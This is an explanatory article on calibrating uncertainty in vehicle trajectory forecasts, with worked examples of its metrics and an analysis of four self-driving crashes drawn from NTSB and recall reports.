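# Uncertainty quantification for vehicle trajectory prediction and other continuous structured prediction tasks

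## Why a calibrated path forecast is harder than a calibrated label

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the task of predicting where a road user will be over the next few seconds. Self-driving cars depend on it to plan a path that allows for where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians may go. Nobody can know that for certain, so a usable forecast includes an estimate of how far to trust it. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how to produce and check these estimates.

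Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Shifts* that researchers had developed most uncertainty quantification methods on image classification, where the answer is one label from a fixed list, or on small regression tasks, where the answer is usually one number. A path is instead a long list of numbers that depend on one another, so trajectory prediction is a continuous structured prediction task.

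### What a trajectory forecaster produces

A trajectory forecast gives an agent's position at each of $T$ future moments, where an agent is any road user whose motion the system forecasts. For each agent, the forecaster uses the agent's last second or so of motion, the recent motion of the other agents, and a map with lanes, crossings and traffic lights. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, defines the learning target as the conditional distribution $P(Y \mid X, C)$, which is the probability of each future path $Y$ given the observed path $X$ and the context $C$.

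The horizon is how far ahead the forecast reaches. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) compared the self-driving company Waymo's new Open Motion Dataset, which has an 8-second horizon, with four earlier datasets whose horizons ran from 3 to 6 seconds. Most of these datasets record ten positions a second, though nuScenes records two. At ten positions a second, an 8-second forecast has $T = 80$ positions, or 160 coordinates, for each agent, and Waymo's standard test requires forecasts for up to eight agents in a scene.

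A single path cannot express uncertainty, so forecasting models return several. In the Waymo task, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes it, a model receives one second of motion and must output six paths for each agent, each with a likelihood. The other common output is a probability density, usually a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre at every time step. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) calls such mixtures "a de facto standard in the field". Ideally, each path or mixture component represents one mode, a distinct kind of future such as turning left or going straight.

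The forecast then goes to the planner, the module that picks the car's own path. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele et al., 2025) describes how the planner combines forecasts with traffic rules and the map to decide whether to brake, accelerate or change lanes. A forecast that is too vague can leave the car waiting at a junction it could safely cross, and one that is narrow and wrong can send it into a space another car is about to occupy. In 9,059 real-world scenarios, Da and colleagues found only a weak relation between a forecaster's average distance error and how well the car then drove.

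Distance errors are nevertheless the usual scores. Write $y_t$ for the true position at step $t$ and $\hat y_t^{\,k}$ for the position on the $k$-th of $K$ predicted paths. The average and the final distance between the true path and the closest predicted one are

$$\text{minADE} = \min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert y_t - \hat y_t^{\,k} \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE} = \min_k \lVert y_T - \hat y_T^{\,k} \rVert .$$

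Neither formula uses the likelihoods of the paths. Stanford AI Lab objected that choosing the closest path requires knowing the future, which is not possible on the road. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) adds that the best of 20 paths can move closer to the true path without the probabilities becoming better calibrated.

The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, does take the probabilities into account. It is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast $p$ gave to what happened,

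$$\text{NLL} = -\log p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid X, C),$$

and lower is better. NLL is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true beliefs. In the notation of Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization*, a score $S$ is proper if, whenever outcomes really follow a distribution $F$, no other forecast $G$ has a lower expected score than $F$ itself. Propriety concerns the average over endless data. It does not stop a network trained on NLL from coming out over- or under-confident, as Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, observe of forecasters that output Gaussians.

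### Calibration of a label

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For a classifier it is easy to state: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the standard check. They sort the predictions on a test set into $M$ bins by confidence, and in each bin $B_m$ they compare the share of correct answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. A plot of one against the other is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated classifier lies on its diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ predictions:

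$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 images fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, with an average confidence of 0.86, and the classifier gets 240 of them right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.06, and the bin adds 0.018 to the ECE.

Guo and colleagues found errors of 4 to 10% on most of the datasets they tried, generally from overconfidence. Their best remedy was temperature scaling. A classifier produces one raw score $z_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $T$ first (a temperature here, not the number of time steps):

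$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. One chooses $T$ by minimising the NLL on held-out data. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fitting this one parameter cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) later proved that the fitting problem is convex, so any decent optimiser can solve it, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that keeps every predicted label the same.

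A good forecast is sharp as well as calibrated, which means that its distribution is as narrow as it can be while staying calibrated. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

Calibrating labels is tractable because each prediction is either right or wrong. Pictures of a fox and a tractor can therefore go into the same confidence bin, and thousands of unrelated images can be used to fit a single temperature.

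### Calibration of one number

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature is never exactly right, so there is no accuracy to compare with confidence. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, compare quantiles instead. The forecast for each case is a cumulative distribution $F$, where $F(y)$ is the stated probability that the outcome will be $y$ or less. The forecaster is calibrated if the outcome falls below the stated 10% quantile in 10% of cases, below the 50% quantile in half of them, and so on for every level $p$:

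$$P\bigl(Y \le F^{-1}(p)\bigr) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

A calibrated 90% interval contains the true outcome in 90% of cases. This share is called the interval's coverage.

Recalibrating a forecast of a single number resembles temperature scaling. Let $F$ be the forecast's cumulative distribution function. On held-out data, one counts how often outcomes fell below each stated quantile and fits an increasing curve $R$ that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the stated 95% quantile, $R$ relabels it as the 80% quantile. The new forecast is $R(F(y))$. This works because numbers have an order, so $F(y)$ can give the probability that the forecast assigned to values no greater than the outcome $y$. That probability is between 0 and 1 whatever the units, so one curve can be fitted to all cases.

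The quantile check, however, pools all cases, whereas a classifier's bins group predictions of equal confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that exploits this pooling. The true value always follows the same standard Gaussian. For each case, the forecaster draws a random width, unrelated to anything in the data, and reports a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) of that width. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated by the quantile definition, but its widths give no information about which cases are uncertain.

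Levi and colleagues therefore group cases into bins by their predicted standard deviation $\sigma$ and check that the typical error in each bin matches it. They recalibrate by multiplying every $\sigma$ by one constant, fitted on held-out data by minimizing NLL, which is the closest analogue of temperature scaling. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$, the square of the best constant is the average of $(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. A forecaster that predicts the same $\sigma$ every time can still pass the binned check, so they also report how much the predicted $\sigma$ varies.

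### One outcome for each situation

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the natural definition of calibration for a path: if a system claims 90% confidence, the true future should lie within its bounds 90% of the time. It also says that calibration has received far less attention in motion prediction than uncertainty quantification in general. One reason is that this definition is hard to test.

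Each traffic situation happens only once, so a recorded path is a single draw from a distribution that may have several modes. If a forecaster gives a car a 70% chance of going straight and a 30% chance of turning left, and the car turns left, that outcome neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Images also have one label each, but the picture usually determines it, so a single label reveals nearly the whole conditional distribution.

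Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, tried to get round this by rebuilding real scenes in a simulator and asking people to steer a pedestrian onward from the same past. They collected 750 continuations for 127 pedestrians, an average of 5.9 each. These continuations can be used to test whether a forecaster covers the plausible futures, but not whether its probabilities are right, because the researchers told participants which destination to head for.

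The alternative is to pool many situations, but pooling hides failures. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose 95% intervals are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. The same can happen with traffic forecasts because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, vehicles mostly drive straight at constant speed. If turns across oncoming traffic made up 5% of a test set, a forecaster could miss every one of them and still report 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues also recount a proof that, without assumptions about the data, intervals that guarantee coverage in every individual situation must have infinite expected length at almost every input that varies continuously.

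### Linked errors: eight steps at 90%

A marginal statement concerns one time step, coordinate or agent on its own, while a joint statement concerns all of them together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% region for each of the next eight seconds, and each region is marginally correct, meaning it contains the car in exactly 90% of cases. Those eight marginal rates don't determine how often the car stays inside all eight regions.

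Suppose a forecast gives a region for each of eight time steps, and each region contains the car 90% of the time. Joint coverage, the probability that the car is inside all eight regions, depends on how the misses overlap. If a car outside one region is always outside all of them, joint coverage is 90%. If no car ever misses more than one region, the eight 10% misses add up to 80% of all cases, and joint coverage is 20%. Eight regions that each have exactly 90% coverage can therefore give any joint coverage from 20% to 90%. If the steps are independent, joint coverage is $0.9^8$, or 43%, and each step would need a 98.7% region to give 90% for the path.

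Real errors are strongly correlated across time steps. A car that brakes earlier than expected is behind its forecast position at every later step. This should move joint coverage towards the upper end of its possible range, though the size of the effect depends on the manoeuvre. A planner that has to avoid contact throughout the next eight seconds needs the joint coverage.

Agents' futures also depend on each other. If two cars approach a merge and each is equally likely to go first, a forecast that treats them as independent gets both marginal probabilities right, but it assigns a 25% chance to both going first, which would be a collision, and a 25% chance to neither going first. Ettinger and colleagues built the interactive part of the Waymo dataset around such pairs because most existing models forecast each agent separately.

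In practice, most checks are marginal. *MultiXNet* (2020), which forecasts the paths of three kinds of road user, gives separate reliability diagrams for the along-track and cross-track directions, but only at a horizon of 3 seconds. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) builds regions that aim for marginal coverage at each horizon. Marginal calibration can also change along the path. In *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021), the reliability of pedestrian forecasts differed considerably between 0.44 and 2.52 seconds, and the later forecasts were better calibrated.

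### Several modes: the T-junction

A car arrives at a T-junction. At the end of the forecast horizon, it will be 10 m to the left or 10 m to the right with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 1 m around either point. The mean position is the mouth of the junction, at 0. The overall variance is $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$ square metres, so the overall standard deviation is about 10 m.

A single Gaussian with this mean and variance peaks where no car ends up, and it gives about an 8% chance that the car will stop within a metre of that spot. Its 90% interval runs from −16.5 m to +16.5 m and contains practically every outcome, so a coverage check at that level would show only that the forecast is somewhat too cautious. Its 50% interval, from −6.8 m to +6.8 m, contains fewer than one car in a thousand. The true two-peaked mixture reaches 90% coverage with two intervals of 3.3 m each, which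 together are a fifth as long as the Gaussian's 90% interval. NLL does distinguish the two forecasts, averaging 3.7 for the single Gaussian and 2.1 for the mixture.

Quantile recalibration could repair this forecast if every case in the data were this same junction, because the curve $R$ would reshape the single Gaussian into two peaks. But test sets mix junctions with straight roads, and recalibration applies the same curve to all of them.

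Something similar happens with real driving data. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), a model limited to one path predicted roughly the average of going straight and turning right. With two paths, it separated the two manoeuvres, and with four, it also split the straight one into a fast and a slow version.

### No order and no fixed unit

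Kuleshov's recalibration requires a definition of which outcomes lie below a quantile. The definition is obvious for a single number, but not for a point in a plane, and even less so for a Waymo path, which has 160 dimensions. A box, an ellipse and a contour of equal density can each contain 90% of the probability but exclude different outcomes. Laajil and colleagues note that quantiles in several dimensions are not unique, and that the joint cumulative probability of the outcome is no longer evenly spread between 0 and 1, even when the forecast is perfect. With two independent coordinates, for instance, a perfect forecast puts that value below 0.5 in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for a single number.

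Taking quantiles in every direction at once does not help much. The region that remains after cutting away the extreme 10% in each direction covers less than 90%, and the shortfall grows with the dimension. *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning* (2021) reports that a true 90% region in three dimensions needs the 99.38% quantile in each direction. That figure matches a Gaussian distribution, and the same calculation for eight positions in the plane (16 numbers) gives a quantile that only about one case in 1.6 million would exceed. The remaining option is to reduce each path to a single number, such as its average position or its density under the forecast, and calibrate that number. Each choice tests one aspect of the forecast and misses others. Weather forecasters have done much of the work on this problem.

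NLL avoids the question of order, but it has no lower bound for a path forecast. A label's probability cannot exceed 1, so its NLL cannot fall below 0, the score of a perfect forecast, whereas a density can be arbitrarily high. For a parked car, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm has a peak density of about 40 per metre, and one with a standard deviation of 1 mm has a peak of about 400. Each tenfold narrowing lowers the best attainable NLL by 2.3 per coordinate. A few stationary cars can therefore outweigh many hard cases in an average.

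The NLL also depends on units. Restating an eight-step path in centimetres instead of metres adds 74 to its NLL, though the forecast is the same. The difference in NLL between two forecasters stays the same if both are scored on the same data in the same units, but readers cannot tell from an NLL alone whether a forecaster is good.

### One number for a whole path

A car that may slow down or hand control to a person when it is unsure needs a simple signal of its uncertainty. Malinin and colleagues therefore judge uncertainty for each prediction as a whole. A high value should go with a large error. A classifier's top confidence is enough to provide this signal, but for a path, someone has to decide how to reduce the forecast to a single value. The covariance matrix of 80 positions in the plane, which records how every coordinate varies with every other, has 12,880 distinct entries, and a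 mixture has one such matrix for each mode.

Summarizing a path forecast's uncertainty in one number loses information. Errors grow with the horizon, so an average over time mostly reflects the last seconds, while the first second matters most for emergency braking. Da and colleagues measure the spread of a forecast by merging its modes into one ellipse at each step and averaging a quantity proportional to the ellipses' areas. This measure gives the same score to the two-way T-junction forecast and to a single continuous spread 10 m wide, though a planner could route a vehicle between the two peaks of the T-junction forecast but not through the continuous spread.

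A single uncertainty score combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data, as when a driver's intention is undisclosed. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or a better model could reduce it. It may be right for a car to proceed carefully when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and not to rely on the model at all when it is epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty is usually estimated by training several models separately on the same task, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. This is harder for paths than for labels, because label probabilities can be compared class by class, while comparing path forecasts first requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of possible futures.

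### Where labels are hard too

The contrast between labels and paths has limits, because ECE measures only the calibration of the confidence in the winning label, and calibrating a whole vector of class probabilities is much harder. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, a correction whose number of parameters grows with the square of the number of classes. It raised the 110-layer network's error on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49% and failed to converge on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

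An image classifier can have a low ECE over all images but a high one for some kind of image, just as a path forecast can have good average coverage but poor coverage at left turns. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) attributes the impossibility of case-by-case guarantees to continuously varying inputs, which image classifiers also have.

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use, affects labels as well as paths. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under shift. A temperature fitted on the old data is not guaranteed to keep the model calibrated on the new data. Some outputs made of labels are also structured. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish a language model's calibration on the next word fragment from its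 calibration on the meaning of a whole answer, and report that reinforcement learning can damage both.

Conversely, part of a path forecast can be checked like a label. If a model predicts $K$ paths, one can treat their weights as a classifier's probabilities for which path will be closest to the truth, and bin them to check calibration. The 2018 study of multimodal predictions did this and found that the weights were close to the observed frequencies. *TrajFlow* (2025), a later forecaster on the Waymo data, shows failures in this kind of confidence. In some scenes it predicted a path near the truth but did not rank it first. Even when the weights are well calibrated, the closest of six paths may be several metres from where the car went.

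## Four crashes that followed wrong motion forecasts

Between 2018 and 2025, cars from four self-driving companies hit another road user after their software wrongly forecast how it would move. The first crash, in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from the car's data. The main records of the other three, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Las Vegas, are recall reports that the companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the recall notice informs the public of a software update. No cars had to go back to a garage for these recalls, because all three companies had updated them before filing.

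### Tempe, 2018: a forecast that kept starting over

On the evening of 18 March 2018, software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving a Volvo SUV at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with a human operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never identified her as a pedestrian.

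The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software made its forecasts. The software first combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It usually assigned the object a goal based on that class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane got the goal of driving along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to generate several possible paths.

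Two rules made this procedure error-prone. When the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's tracking history. It also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline of what happened, condensed here.

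| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and left through lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
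| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

After each change of class, the software had no record of the woman's past motion to extrapolate, and every time except the last its forecast was "static". When a class lasted long enough to build up a history, the software assigned her the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane. She was walking across the lanes the whole time. At 1.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would stay still and planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan was impossible 0.3 seconds later, when the software classed her as a bicycle again. This time it immediately assigned her the goal of travelling along the SUV's lane, despite the missing history.

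The repeated changes of class were a sign that the software did not know what it was tracking. A forecast can include this uncertainty by weighting the forecast for each class $c$ by the probability of that class:

$$P(Y \mid X, C) = \sum_c P(c \mid X, C)\, P(Y \mid X, C, c) .$$

The observed path $X$ appears in every term, so a change in the most probable class changes the weights but keeps all of $X$. Some of the Gaussian forecasters discussed later pass on perception uncertainty in a similar way. Uber's software instead based its forecast on the class that was currently most probable, and discarded part of $X$ when that class changed.

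Weighting the classes would probably not have been enough by itself. The "static" and "left through lane" forecasts both placed the woman outside the SUV's path, so any mixture of the two would have too. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it continually classed as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers. But her tracking history showed sideways motion regardless of her class.

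Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It then replayed the crash data through a version from September 2018 and told the NTSB that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her crossing and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. That version contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

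With a correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV could still have stopped just in time if it had braked immediately. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and its limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, was 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a full stop from 45 mph takes about 42 m. Based on the NTSB's speed readings, the SUV was a little over 45 m from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 m remained.

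Other safeguards then failed. When avoiding a collision required more than the permitted braking, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber said it had added the delay because of false alarms. The delay was in effect a fixed allowance for uncertainty, lasting one second however strong the evidence of a hazard was. The SUV was still travelling at 39 mph when it struck the woman.

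The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Other factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber's software switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving.

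### San Francisco, 2023: the hidden half of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus had pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then slowed down. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* describes this behaviour as "reasonable and predictable".

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 300 vehicles, describes the sequence. At first the car's sensors detected both sections of the bus. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus began to brake. The software had identified the bus as one that could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the front. It also treated the hidden front section as still moving forward with the traffic. The car therefore started braking too late, although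 its sensors detected the rear section slowing down.

Uncertainty about a hidden object grows quickly. Suppose a bus may brake at up to 2 m/s². One second after the front section disappears from view, it may be 1 m behind the place where constant speed would have put it, and after three seconds it may be 9 m behind. The rear section, meanwhile, gives fresh evidence about the front, because the two are joined. If $v_f$ is the extrapolated speed of the front, $v_r$ is the measured speed of the rear, and their errors are independent with standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_r$, the standard way to combine them is

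$$\hat v = \frac{v_f/\sigma_f^2 + v_r/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_f^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2} .$$

For example, an extrapolated speed of 6 m/s (standard deviation 2 m/s) and a measured speed of 2 m/s (standard deviation 0.5 m/s) combine to about 2.2 m/s. The longer the front stays hidden, the larger $\sigma_f$ becomes and the closer the estimate moves to the measured speed of the rear. Cruise has not described how its software weighed the two sections, but it says the car reacted to the predicted actions of the front rather than the actual actions of the rear. The formula behaves the same way when $\sigma_f$ is far too small.

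Cruise judged the error exceptionally rare. Its cars met such buses every day and had driven over a million driverless miles without another crash of this kind, and even very similar situations hardly ever produced one in simulation. But the faulty code had been in use only since 12 January, so the mileage is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Phoenix, 2023: two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving straight along a shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the traffic lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup again. Waymo's *Report 30270-7013* puts the first contact at 10:25 a.m. Pacific time, with the car at 35 mph, and *Report 30270-6878* puts the second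 at 10:27, at 23 mph. Both cars were moving in the same direction as the pickup, so the impacts were slight, and nobody was injured.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, attributes both contacts to a wrong forecast of the pickup's motion. Waymo blamed the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the vehicle towing it, but did not disclose where its software predicted the pickup would go. Vehicles normally move the way they point, and a towed vehicle normally follows directly behind the one that pulls it, but the pickup did neither. A forecaster that relied on the pickup's orientation would have predicted that it would move off at an angle.

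The pickup would go wherever the tow truck went, so its future was not really ambiguous. The relevant uncertainty was epistemic. The software had probably been exposed to few or no examples like this, so its forecast should have been wide. The next section describes a benchmark that tests whether forecasters can detect unfamiliar conditions. Recent forecast errors may also have provided a simpler warning. The pickup stayed at the same angle as the car approached, so if the software kept predicting that the pickup would move off, those forecasts were already turning out wrong.

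The second contact shows that cars in a fleet running the same software can repeat each other's errors. Two human drivers who pass the same odd obstacle can misjudge it more or less independently, but if one copy of a program misreads it, another copy that approaches it in the same way very likely will too. Any given car is very unlikely to meet a pickup at such an angle, but once one car has hit it, the next is likely to hit it as well. If the errors were independent, two collisions within a few minutes would be almost impossible. Comparing the two cars' forecasts would not have revealed the problem either, because both would have been wrong in the same way.

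The uniformity also helps with repairs, because one correction works for every car. Waymo began sending out an update on 20 December and finished on 12 January.

### Las Vegas, 2025: an evasive plan built on one forecast

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was driving in the right lane of a Las Vegas street when a passenger car began to pull out, apparently to turn left across its path. According to Zoox's *Report 30610-10473* (2025), a crash report to NHTSA, the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would continue. The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the car's front left side at a listed speed of 11 mph. Zoox at first reported no injuries, but the other driver later claimed neck, back and wrist pain.

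Steering right made sense only if the car kept moving, because it would then have crossed in front of the robotaxi and left free space behind it, on the right. Instead, the car stopped in that space, and the robotaxi's original lane was clear. Staying in that lane would probably have avoided the crash.

Of the four companies, only Zoox mentioned confidence. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covered 270 vehicles, describes another vehicle edging out of a driveway and stopping as the robotaxi approaches at more than 40 mph. The software "may make an inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle will keep moving, plan a path based on that prediction and then be unable to respond in time.

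A simplified calculation shows why the confidence matters as well as the forecast. Let $q$ be the probability that the car goes on. Steering right leads to a crash if the car stops, which has probability $1-q$. Braking in the lane leads to a crash if the car goes on and the robotaxi cannot stop in time. Call the chance of failing to stop $r$, so that the total risk is $qr$. If both crashes are equally bad, steering is the safer choice only when

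$$1-q < qr, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{1}{1+r} .$$

With $r = 0.1$, the robotaxi should steer only if $q$ is above 0.91. Suppose the forecaster reports 0.99, but cars in this situation go on only 70% of the time. The planner then steers, with a 30% risk of a crash, when braking in its lane would have carried a 7% risk. The forecaster still ranked the two modes correctly, because "goes on" is the more likely future at either probability. A distance score such as minADE would not penalise the wrong probability, as long as the forecaster also returned a path on which the car stops.

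Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph. One likely reason is that braking distance grows with the square of speed and is about 65% longer at 45 mph than at 35. A slower car can wait to see what the other driver does before it commits to a plan. Zoox paused its driverless operations after the crash, resumed them two days later in areas with speed limits below 40 mph, and had updated every vehicle by 17 April.

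Zoox's accounts differ on how the car approached the robotaxi's lane. The recall report concerns vehicles that creep forward, which suggests a hesitant driver, but in a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the company said that the car was "quickly approaching" the lane. A confident forecast that the car would keep going is easier to defend if it was moving fast.

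Cruise had an earlier crash of the same type. In June 2022, one of its cars was turning left at a San Francisco junction as another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight on and hit it near the back. The crash injured two people (Shepardson, 2022, *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*), and Cruise recalled the software in 80 vehicles. The lane markings suggested that the oncoming car would turn right, but its speed was a reason to doubt that. The police considered the speeding driver most at fault.

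A forecaster that assigns too much probability to dangerous futures can also cause crashes. In March 2025, Zoox decided to file a recall over two 2024 crashes in which its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard and motorcycles hit them from behind. In one, the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" with the motorcycle.

### Four ways to lose uncertainty

The companies did not classify these errors, but their descriptions point to four different mechanisms.

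| Crash | Source of the uncertainty | How the forecast lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | What kind of road user it was | Followed one class at a time and discarded past motion |
| San Francisco | The motion of a hidden section | Extrapolated it and gave too little weight to the visible section |
| Phoenix | An arrangement of vehicles unlike ordinary traffic | Probably treated the pickup like an ordinary vehicle |
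| Las Vegas | Whether a driver would go or wait | Put too much weight on one mode |

The types overlap. Tempe also involved a situation that the designers had not provided for, and the forecast for the bus assigned too high a probability to one future. But the types call for different remedies. In Phoenix, the uncertainty was epistemic, and more examples of towed vehicles would have helped. In Las Vegas, it was largely aleatoric because the driver may not have decided yet what to do, so the forecaster needed to assign realistic probabilities to both futures.

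### Why the records cannot show miscalibration

None of the four records includes a probability. The NTSB published the most detail, but its timeline lists only one predicted path at each moment, even though Uber's software generated several. The records therefore show that the forecasts were wrong, and in Zoox's case that the company considered its software overconfident, but not how far stated probabilities were from observed frequencies.

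Even a well-calibrated forecaster would sometimes be involved in crashes like these. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 99% chance that a car will pull out in each of 100,000 encounters. The car will wait in 1,000 of them. Any crash caused by wrongly expecting the car to pull out must come from those 1,000, so an investigator would find a confident but wrong forecast in every such crash. To tell this forecaster from an overconfident one, the investigator would need to know how often its 99% forecasts came true in all the encounters, including the great majority that ended without a crash.

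The recall reports contain no such counts. The nearest thing is Cruise's statement that the 2022 crash was the only incident of its kind in over 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. That is a crash rate, so it leaves out wrong forecasts that did no harm.

### Later recalls

Several recalls since the Las Vegas crash have had other causes. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed three weeks after the report on overconfidence, concerns robotaxis that could lose track of a person lying beside them. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* covers robotaxis that crossed lane lines unnecessarily, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers robotaxis that failed to detect heavy smoke. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones.

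Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes the case closest to a prediction error. It covers 223 test vehicles that operate with a person on board. NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2026 after 21 incidents. Avride's software could move a car into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle already there because, according to the company, it "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This confidence concerns the car's own manoeuvre, and Avride did not say whether a wrong forecast of the other vehicle caused the error. The remedy restricts sideways manoeuvres and blocks lane changes when the software identifies a potential conflict.

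## The Shifts benchmark: forecasting in unfamiliar cities

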